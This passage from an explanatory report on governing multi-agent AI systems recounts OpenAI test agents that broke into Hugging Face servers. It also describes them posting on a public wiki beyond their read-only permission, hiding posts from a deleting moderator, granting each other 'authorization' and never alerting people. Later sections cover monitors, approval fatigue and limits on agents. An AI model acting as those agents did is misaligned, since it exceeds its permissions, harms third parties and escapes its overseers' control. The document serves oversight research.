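Some agents refused to join. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and called it "clearly unethical". A few also took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

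Other agents objected to one tactic and accepted the rest. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan. METR thinks the vetoing agent probably also took part in the attack. Ethical doubts like these appeared often in the agents' reasoning but rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then noted that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and continued.

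No agent alerted a person. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so, none of which looked for a reporting channel. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials, and another that there was no user to tell. A reporting channel would have given the second agent someone to tell, but the first would also have needed an instruction to report.

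Some agents treated the board as an authority, reporting problems to it and accepting permission from it. One agent had paused because its instructions covered only the test program, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first welcomed this as an "authorization" and carried on. Here the agents' conventions took the place of a human decision, which makes them a concern for anyone governing agents, even if nobody enforced them.

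### Impossible tasks and learned collaboration

OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to tasks that agents could neither solve nor abandon. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Unlike agents that could finish their task and leave, those with an impossible task kept searching, found the board, and met others in the same position.

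The link is strong, but impossibility was not the only factor. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board, and agents stuck on hard tasks tend to use more of their budget. A direct test would give agents tasks known to be impossible, let half of them report this and stop without penalty, and compare how many in each group looked for other agents.

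Within hours of opening the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test required. They kept working because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and mistakenly concluded that a grader would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so days of work did not improve their scores. Simon distinguishes between coordinating well, holding accurate beliefs and staying within authorised bounds. The agents made some progress on the first but failed at the other two. Signatures could show who had repeated the claim about the grader, but not whether it was true.

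OpenAI attributes the collaboration itself to training. It teaches some models to delegate work and exchange messages through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to settings without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's account, but it would also fit agents discovering during training that messages helped them earn rewards, whether or not they had ever used the official tool. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that had no collaborative training.

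Whatever its cause, the behaviour is not confined to OpenAI's models. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate runs, mostly of Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public code repository into a shared message board.

### The public wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents, working on timed research questions, had meanwhile been posting on a public website, although they had permission only to read the web. Their main board was DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts there. The posts appeared under some 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), though one agent could use several. The agents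 mostly traded answers and ways around their restrictions.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. A human moderator began deleting them on 2 June. On 19 June the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ", which would be deleted last. The similar "zz" prefix on the other board is a coincidence, since it moved messages to the top of a list. The moderator was trying to govern agents without knowing who owned them or being able to change their instructions, and the agents responded to the deletions only by moving.

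Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. The Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who uncovered the case, found that visitors linked to OpenAI had come to the wiki shortly before the posts stopped, and inferred that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI acted against one agent message board five days before on-call staff let a run involving another board continue. A shared record of cases might have helped staff connect the two.

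The public learned of the wiki only on 4 September, from the collective's report and a Reuters story. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. It then acknowledged the case and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the industry has no standard for disclosing them, and that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* adds that OpenAI disputed the word "hacking".

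Without a standard, OpenAI had no form to fill in, but that doesn't explain why it didn't disclose the incident. It had already told the public about Hugging Face and could have added a paragraph about the wiki. Disclosure would also have helped other site owners look for the same thing. Within days of the first report, researchers had identified more affected sites; Fortune's *OpenAI rogue AI agents reached 12 more websites* (2026) counts 12.

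### A society of agents, or a company's experiment

OpenAI describes the July board as an "ecosystem", and agents on it called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". Simon argues that "message board" is the wrong term because it describes only where the agents wrote, and they created a social network there. He previously studied how people communicate in emergencies, including the 2013 attack on the Westgate mall in Nairobi. People who lose their usual channels gather on whatever channels remain and improvise names, norms and a division of labour. He finds the same pattern in both incidents.

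The comparison with people in a disaster is useful for deciding what to examine, such as which channels remain open and whether anyone can check a claim. It is weaker as an explanation, because people in a disaster have lost a channel they relied on, whereas OpenAI had never given these agents one. The agents were also mostly copies of one model working on similar tasks, which could account for much of their agreement. Simon accepts that shared training may explain the parallel inventions, and he makes no claim about the agents' motives. The board would also not meet Lee and colleagues' stricter definition of a society.

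Describing the agents as a society, or as a swarm that gathers, organises and attacks, can also obscure OpenAI's responsibility. Such a description can be accurate, but OpenAI was still able to stop the agents. It set the impossible tasks, ran the agents without the safeguards its customers' models have, and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had broken into its package store. In its technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", although its staff had seen agents using message boards in both May and June.

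The terms of the outside review have drawn similar criticism. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend for access on the companies they examine, and so have to weigh how hard to press them. METR writes that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### What OpenAI changed

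OpenAI now calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and its remedies come close to the ruling it did not make in May. It plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs a formal trigger for escalation, whether or not the coordination has caused damage. Agents may still communicate on a common task through a tool OpenAI provides, so later cases can be judged by whether agents used an approved channel or opened their own.

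On 27 June, the run continued by default because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed that default as well. Automated monitors now read the reasoning of agents in training and testing, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they should do well on it. The monitors also depend on agents reasoning in readable text, and Nolan reports that OpenAI's newer Astra model reveals much less in its written reasoning.

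Other changes address the causes. OpenAI is rewarding models that recognise a broken task and either ask for help or stop, and is training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It has also tightened its sandboxes and paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. In an early experiment, giving agents the instructions and harness from its consumer products cut their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The experiment did not measure whether they would still build a message board.

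The least finished part of OpenAI's plan is its assignment of responsibilities. The plan lists decisions that need a clear owner, including pausing a run, telling the affected parties and approving a restart, but OpenAI had not yet named the owners when it published the plan in August.

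## What people decide and what they delegate

An organisation can name an owner for every decision its agents make, but the owner may be unable to oversee them all. One person can follow most of what a single agent does, but nobody can follow a thousand agents. Whoever is in charge of a large group of agents therefore has to spend less time directing their actions and more time setting the rules they follow.

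### From operator to governor

The five roles that Feng and colleagues describe differ mainly in how a user can step in.

| Role | What the user does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Controls the whole workflow |
| **Collaborator** | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Edits the plan or takes over at any time |
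| **Consultant** | Gives the agent advice and preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| **Approver** | Signs off on consequential actions and supplies things like passwords | Answers yes or no when the agent asks |
| **Observer** | Reads the activity log | Has only an emergency off-switch |

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

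Each role describes a user and an agent sharing a task. A governor's work is different. At the accounting firm with forty invoice-paying agents, the governor:

- **makes rules**, for example that the payment software must refuse any invoice without a completed bank check;
- **appoints and removes agents**, which includes deciding what a forty-first agent may access;
- **rules on exceptions**, such as a flooded supplier that needs its money before the check is complete;
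- **revises the rules** when they turn out to hold up honest suppliers for no good reason.

An approver can refuse one payment and an observer can switch off an agent, but neither action sets a rule for later payments or for the agent's replacement.

The governor also chooses which of the five roles everyone else will have. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before each step. They propose that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, given its tools and setting. The certificate would have to be renewed if either changed. A firm could apply the same rule internally and decide afresh how much autonomy an agent may have whenever it gets a new tool.

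A certificate for each agent would reveal less about how a group will behave than about how each agent behaves alone. Feng and colleagues expect that agents in a system where all are fully autonomous may communicate very little, but OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages with nobody approving their steps.

### Why nobody can approve everything

If OpenAI had required a person to approve each of the 70,000 messages and files on the July board before other agents could read it, the reviews would have taken about 583 hours at 30 seconds each. That is about 15 people working eight-hour days for five days. The agents also posted outside office hours, and one person would have needed almost ten hours to read the messages from their first three hours.

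Even with enough readers, each would see one message at a time and could easily miss that agents had begun to accept permission from one another.

Reading a random 1 per cent of the board would take much less time, about six hours. The table shows the chance that such a sample would include at least one example of various things. It assumes that the share of coordination messages METR found holds for the whole board.

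| What the board contained | How many | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about coordination | About 3,500 | Practically certain |
| Signed messages | 429 | 99% |
| An invented plot that takes ten messages | 10 | 10% |
| One message sharing working logins | 1 | 1% |

Sampling therefore finds common practices well but tends to miss rare events, even serious ones. A reader would also need to see several examples of a practice to recognise it.

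In exception review, software picks out messages that match a rule, such as any that contain a password, and a person reads only those. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 messages are dangerous, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The reviewer would get 63 dangerous messages and about 700 harmless ones, and would need a little over six hours to read them all. Seven dangerous messages would get through, as would anything nobody had thought to write a rule for, such as the "zz" prefix or a message telling another agent to GO.

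The two methods cover each other's gaps, and together they would take about twelve hours over the five days, which one person could manage. At some companies, people already review mainly the exceptions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks. The agent can often find another way after a block, and the user is interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats.

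Staff at Anthropic have run into the same limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees have turned to what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools that make the agents' work visible, which is already part of a governor's job.

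### How well people supervise agents

People can read a message and still miss what is wrong with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

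An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. Willison agrees that constant requests wear people out, but he points out that the check still let 11 per cent of the commands through, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

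People did much better in a browser game. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who had to approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats, although 7 per cent of players approved everything. Roughly a third of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. The game and the experiment differ too much for a clean comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if people overlook things they rarely see. If they do, a filter helps by making threats less rare as well as by reducing the reading. In the message board example, it cuts the reading to about a hundredth and raises the share of dangerous messages from one in a thousand to one in twelve.

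The kind of decision seems to matter too. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Some of that difference must come from taste, since a user can reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. But the difference still suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

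Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the figure passed 40 per cent by about the 750th session, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Experienced users were approving less in advance and stepping in more often while the agent worked. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that part of the change may only reflect people switching off a default they disliked. The higher interruption rate also does not prove that users interrupted at the right moments.

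Careful review inside a company can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to the code) as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

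| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have approved the extra work with little scrutiny. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses slower damage, such as code that nobody at the firm understands any more. The evidence comes from one firm, and the review figures only describe a trend. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

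An attentive reader could have caught the errors described so far. Judgement calls are harder to supervise because more than one answer is reasonable. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four steps in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. In explaining their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

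A manager would normally insist on making the final recommendation themselves. A coin flip set the agent's lean at this step too, but the effect was weaker and could have been due to chance. The agent's leans at the four earlier steps, however, correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. A person who delegates those earlier steps and keeps only the final recommendation may therefore have little left to decide.

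Deferring to the agent wasn't a mistake in this trial, since either option was defensible, but it becomes a problem when many people do it. Coin flips decided which way each agent leaned here, whereas copies of one model used at work would probably lean the same way. A hundred experts could then reach the same conclusion, each believing they had reached it independently.

### Dividing the decisions in one team

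Suppose the accounting firm's forty agents pay 2,000 invoices a day. At two minutes each, approving them all would take more than eight people working full time. The firm can spare only Leila, the head of payments, who governs the agents, and Omar, her deputy, who acts as an operator for the riskiest payments.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an agent, or giving one a new tool | Leila | It can change how the whole group behaves |
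| Allowing, limiting or banning a new habit | Leila, with written reasons | The ruling will guide later cases |
| First payment to a new or changed bank account | Omar, after phoning the supplier | The money may be impossible to recover |
| Whether a payment needs a bank check | A written rule, which the payment software enforces | The answer should be the same every time |
| How long an agent may hold a claimed invoice | A written rule of two hours | Agents need to know it without asking |
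| Which agent takes which invoice, and how to word a routine query | The agents | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse |
| Stopping all payments | Anyone on the payments team | A needless stop costs a few hours, and a late one could cost much more |

About 30 payments a day go to new or changed accounts. At six minutes a call, checking them takes three hours of Omar's day. He spends two more hours reading 20 other invoices picked at random, which leaves three hours for whatever the agents or the software send him. If new accounts rose to 80 a day, the calls alone would fill his day, and the firm would have to add staff or change the rule. Otherwise Omar would probably start approving payments without comment, as reviewers did at the firm that He and colleagues describe.

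Some matters should go to a person whether or not an agent thinks they are important:

- **Repeated refusals.** The software blocks the same agent three times in a row. Claude Code has a similar trigger and returns to asking its user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.
- **A new channel.** Agents start leaving messages somewhere nobody set up for them, even if they have done no harm.
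- **A gap or a clash in the rules.** No rule covers the case, or two rules give different answers.
- **A complaint** from a supplier or a colleague.
- **Repeated overrides.** Omar overrules the agents on the same point five times in a week, which suggests that the rule itself needs changing.

Software should check for the first two triggers, because an agent may not recognise that something deserves attention. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem for agents that seek approval only for consequential actions. None of the OpenAI agents that METR studied alerted a person.

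Every trigger also needs a recipient, a deadline and a default. Repeated refusals could go to Omar, who has an hour to respond, and the affected payments wait until he does. New channels and repeated overrides could go to Leila. If she is away, her stand-in needs the same authority to stop every agent, or the problem will go to someone who can only deal with part of it.

Leila may well ask an agent to help her draft a ruling. Given the analysts' experience, she should write down her own view and her reasons before reading the agent's. She should also see the evidence for the option it rejected. Neither precaution guarantees an independent decision, but comparing her notes with the final ruling would at least show where the agent had changed her mind.

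### Blame without control

Giving decisions to named people can be unfair to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after the autopilot switched itself off and left the pilots in a situation they did not understand.

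Omar would be in the same position if the accounting firm made him approve all 2,000 invoices. He would have about 14 seconds to look at each invoice, but his name would be on every fraudulent payment. OpenAI's on-call staff would have been in that position too if anyone had blamed them for the lack of a policy covering every run.

The remedy is to match each duty with the means to carry it out. Omar can fairly answer for the 30 payments he has time to check, and Leila for the rules she can change. If Leila asks for a third person and the firm refuses, a record of the request shows who accepted the risk. A company may still be tempted to keep a convenient person to blame, and it remains unclear who should pay when another company's agents are involved. But it becomes easier to spot when someone has been given a job they don't have time to do, because anyone can compare the hours the job requires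 with the hours that person has.

People who stop doing the work may also lose the skill to step in. Heavy reliance on AI can erode developers' ability to check its output, according to evidence cited by He and colleagues. The next generation may never acquire that skill, since Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. Feng and colleagues suggest designs that leave some tasks to people so that they keep learning. For example, Omar could process a few invoices by hand each week and practise stopping the agents every few months.

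Practice of this kind is probably worth the time, but it won't be enough. The 50 analysts were already professionals in the work they were supervising, and they still followed the agent. A governor also needs skills that people don't learn by paying invoices, such as noticing that forty agents have started doing something the same way.

Governors may also come to approve whatever has become normal. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' refusals fell by more than two thirds over a long session, although the commands remained just as dangerous. Feng and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit this by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

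A single careless approval can also become a rule. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had either turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands typed to the computer. An operator who clicks "don't ask again" is making a governor's decision, usually while doing something else. At the accounting firm, only Leila should be able to create a standing permission, and each one should expire after a month or two unless she renews it.

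The firm could also measure whether its reviewers are still attentive by slipping an occasional fake into Omar's queue, much as the experimenters did. If he misses one fake in four, Leila knows that his approval is less reliable than it appears. Omar should know that the fakes exist, and the software must ensure that approving one doesn't move any money. If his score is low, Leila should check whether he has too much work before she faults him.

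### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about a much bigger version of this problem. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people.

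Supporters of delegating decisions to AI argue that once a system can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it decide will lead to deaths. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are measurably safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that people would want to turn decisions over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many other matters, even if they decide them less well.

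Leaders at rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to keep their agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had already used an October lecture at Harvard to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think a handover is inevitable, rather than because they think it is good. If he is right, authority could pass to AI systems without anyone deciding that it should, much as a habit among agents can become policy when nobody objects.

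Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

Anthropic's CEO opposes letting AI govern but accepts that it should do more by itself in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond slogans in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for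 limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in tone, but both say that people should govern, and both sell agents that work for hours unattended. They have yet to settle which of an agent's decisions are part of its task and which amount to governing.

The comparison with self-driving cars is persuasive where people agree on what counts as success and can measure it, as they can with injuries per mile. It is less persuasive when the accounting firm is short of cash and must choose which suppliers to pay late. Even if an agent had always predicted correctly which suppliers would survive a delay, the firm would still have to decide whose losses matter most.

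Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is close to the one between governors and operators, and it is a sensible place to start. The trial with the analysts shows how easily it can blur, because agents that only helped with the analysis still largely determined the recommendation. His rivals' position also has a gap, because people can be formally in control without the time or authority to use that control, as OpenAI's on-call staff were in June.

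## Setting limits before agents interact

If software settles some minor decisions in advance, people have more time for the important ones. For example, payment software can refuse every invoice that lacks a bank check, even when no employee is at work. It is hard to choose limits that keep the agents from failing as a group without stopping them from doing their jobs.

### Blocking, enforcing and revising

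Research on normative multi-agent systems, in which programs interact under explicit norms, distinguishes three kinds of control, which *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) lists as regimentation, enforcement and meta-governance. A railway uses all three. Ticket barriers stop anyone without a ticket (regimentation). Where stations have no barriers, inspectors fine people who haven't paid (enforcement). If inspectors keep fining honest passengers who misread the fares, the railway changes the fares (meta-governance).

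Blocking suits actions that could do permanent harm and that software can recognise in advance, such as paying an unverified account. Unfair treatment of suppliers is harder to block because software cannot detect it from any single payment. A block will also, in rare cases, stop an action that would have been right, so agents need a way to request an exception from someone who can grant one.

Enforcement is better than a limit set in advance when an act is sometimes right, or when only a pattern of acts shows that something is wrong. An agent may have a good reason to give up one invoice it has claimed, but probably not to give up every difficult one. However, enforcement requires somebody to keep watching, and some harm happens before anyone responds.

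A rule needs revising when agents follow it and the result is still bad, or when people keep granting the same exception. If Omar extends the two-hour limit on claimed invoices every Friday, stricter enforcement won't help. But if Leila changes a rule every week, agents and suppliers can't rely on it.

### Social laws

The classic account of limits set in advance is Shoham and Tennenholtz's *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They imagined a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. Nobody could plan every robot's movements, and a central controller might be overwhelmed if robots appealed to it at every encounter. But if every robot keeps to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

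Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in any state where condition φ holds. For example, a could be "move left" and φ could be "the robot is in an odd-numbered row". A law is useful if each agent can still find a plan that takes it from any state that matters to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

Suppose several robots share a floor divided into a four-by-four grid of squares. They move one square at a time and collide if they land on the same square. Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law requires every robot to move constantly along a fixed loop through all sixteen squares. Since the robots all advance together, the gaps between them never change and they can't collide. But a robot that needs to reach the square directly behind it must go all the way round the loop, which takes 15 steps. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, it would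 take almost a million.

Their second law is for large floors with relatively few robots, each able to sense others one square away. It sets out a network of one-way streets. Robots must give way at junctions to whichever arrived first and follow a fixed procedure inside the blocks between streets, but they otherwise choose their own routes. They never collide, and a trip that takes t steps on an empty floor n squares wide takes at most about t + 2n. Crossing a very large floor therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would for a robot alone. The guarantee is much weaker for short trips, because even a trip of one square may be delayed by the full 2n steps.

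A stricter law makes the other robots more predictable, but it leaves each robot fewer actions to choose from. A law that forbade all movement would be completely safe, but the robots couldn't do anything useful. The second law gives robots more freedom and is just as safe, but it requires sensors that the first law doesn't. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) prefer the law with the fewest constraints when several would work, because it leaves agents the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

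Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Designers can often find one without such a method. For example, they can see, without simulating any agent's route, that a rule to keep right works.

The two hospitals that buy gloves could adopt a simple social law. In odd weeks North may order only on Monday and South only on Tuesday, and in even weeks they swap. Their orders can't clash, and South no longer waits for an order that may never come. But a hospital that runs short on Thursday has to wait until the following week, unless the law allows for emergencies.

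The theory of social laws assumes that agents obey them, but Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that obeying some laws may be irrational when the agents have different designers. Language models can also misread a law in their prompt or lose track of it, which is a reason to build the most important limits into the software around the models.

### Six limits for language-model agents

| Limit | Group failure it addresses | What it costs | Sign that it isn't working |
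|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can write to shared memory and files** | One agent's mistake becomes everyone's | Agents repeat work and miss what others know | The same false statement turns up in many agents' work |
| **Who can message whom** | Errors and pressure to conform spread | Useful information arrives late or not at all | Agents leave messages in places meant for something else |
| **Separate credentials** | Agents use one another's access, and nobody can trace who acted | More logins to issue, renew and protect | One login is active in two places at once |
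| **Caps on spending, time and new agents** | Many small actions add up to a large one | Some good work stops halfway | Agents split jobs into pieces just under the cap |
| **A way to ask for help or give up** | Stuck agents look for forbidden routes | People get more questions, and agents drop some solvable tasks | No agent ever reports an impossible task |
| **A mix of models** | Copies of one model make the same mistake together | Each combination needs testing | Agents agree more often but are wrong just as often |

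### Shared memory and files

According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), agents with separate memories don't interfere with one another, but they duplicate work and each sees only part of the whole. A memory store open to all agents fixes both problems, but it becomes cluttered, collects conflicting entries and lacks access control. *Always-On Agents* (2026) also cites research in which malicious content spread more readily through shared memory than through separate memories.

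One compromise is to let every agent read the store but only one change it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a system, Memory-R1, that works this way. At the accounting firm, any agent could propose a note that a supplier has changed banks, but a memory manager would add it only after finding the supplier's letter. The manager's mistakes would reach all forty agents, so its entries deserve more checking than the other agents' notes.

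Controlling who can read shared memory is harder. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service called MemClaw and observed no leaks between separate fleets of agents. But *GateMem* (2026) found that when people with different roles share one pool, no method it tested combined useful answers, strong access control and reliable forgetting after a deletion request. For now, information that some agents must never see is safer in a separate store.

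Agents can also turn other things into shared memory. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents in training that wrote notes to shared infrastructure, often just to remind themselves of something or to test a service. Other agents found the notes and sometimes inferred that they were not alone. In the report's illustration, agents spell out messages in web addresses listed on a shared page. Anyone who wants to limit agents' shared memory therefore has to account for every place where one agent can write and another can read.

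### Who can message whom

If all forty agents at the accounting firm can message one another, there are 780 links between them. If they are connected through one hub agent or in a chain, there are only 39. An error then has fewer routes to travel, but much more depends on each link.

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi et al., 2026) measured the effect of these structures. Five agents, all copies of one model, judged cases such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with a scripted one, always "yes" for men and "no" for women, with a sexist reason. They then counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

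With the small model Qwen3-8B, replacing the hub's first answer changed about 27 per cent of the other agents' decisions, but replacing the answers of up to three agents at the edge changed almost none of the hub's final decisions. In a chain, a biased answer from the first agent changed about 25 per cent of the second agent's decisions. When everyone could message everyone, little changed until the researchers replaced four of the five agents' answers, and even then only about 12 per cent of later decisions changed.

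The results were more worrying in a loop that returned to the first agent. That agent changed its final decision in about 14 per cent of cases when it received the biased answer directly, but in 28 per cent when another agent had paraphrased it. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that paraphrased bias may be harder to recognise. Their scripted reasons were blatant, so subtler bias might spread further than it did here. Models also differed, and one of Google's Gemma models tended to move away from the injected bias in chains.

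Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report better results for hubs in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and structures with the same tools and computing budget. They estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, but only 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked the work before combining it.

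The two results are compatible because a hub can catch other agents' errors when it checks their work, but passes its own errors to everyone when it speaks first. A governor can keep most of the benefit of checking by having the other agents commit to an answer before they see the hub's. Chataigner and colleagues also recommend independent first decisions, because injected bias persisted less when agents had already decided independently.

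Structure also adds work. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, coordination overhead relative to a single agent was 58 per cent for agents working separately, 285 per cent with a coordinator and 515 per cent with a coordinator plus direct messages. A coordinator improved results on financial analysis by 81 per cent, because agents could research different parts of a question at once, but made results 50 per cent worse on a planning task where each step depended on the last. Extra agents also tended to worsen results once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task's problems. Newer models pass that mark on more tasks, so it may sometimes be best to limit a group to one agent.

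### Credentials and permissions

If the forty agents share one login, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a payment, and an operator can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest. Giving each agent its own credentials solves both problems, and OpenAI lists agent identity among the protections for its own long-running agents.

Two agents can each stay within their permissions and together do something neither may do alone. Suppose one agent at a firm may edit suppliers' bank details and another may pay invoices. If the first enters the wrong details and the second pays, the money goes to an account nobody checked. The payment software therefore has to check where the bank details came from as well as whether the second agent may pay.

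*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much setting limits in advance matters. An agent at one organisation held a confidential file and needed a specialist's help. A specialist at another organisation offered the better result, but the agent could share the file with them only after approval or an authorised clean-up. The agent could also turn to a colleague, ask for approval or refuse the task. X ran 384 episodes under each of six arrangements, using four models.

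| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) |
| Software that checks the file's original restriction | 0 |

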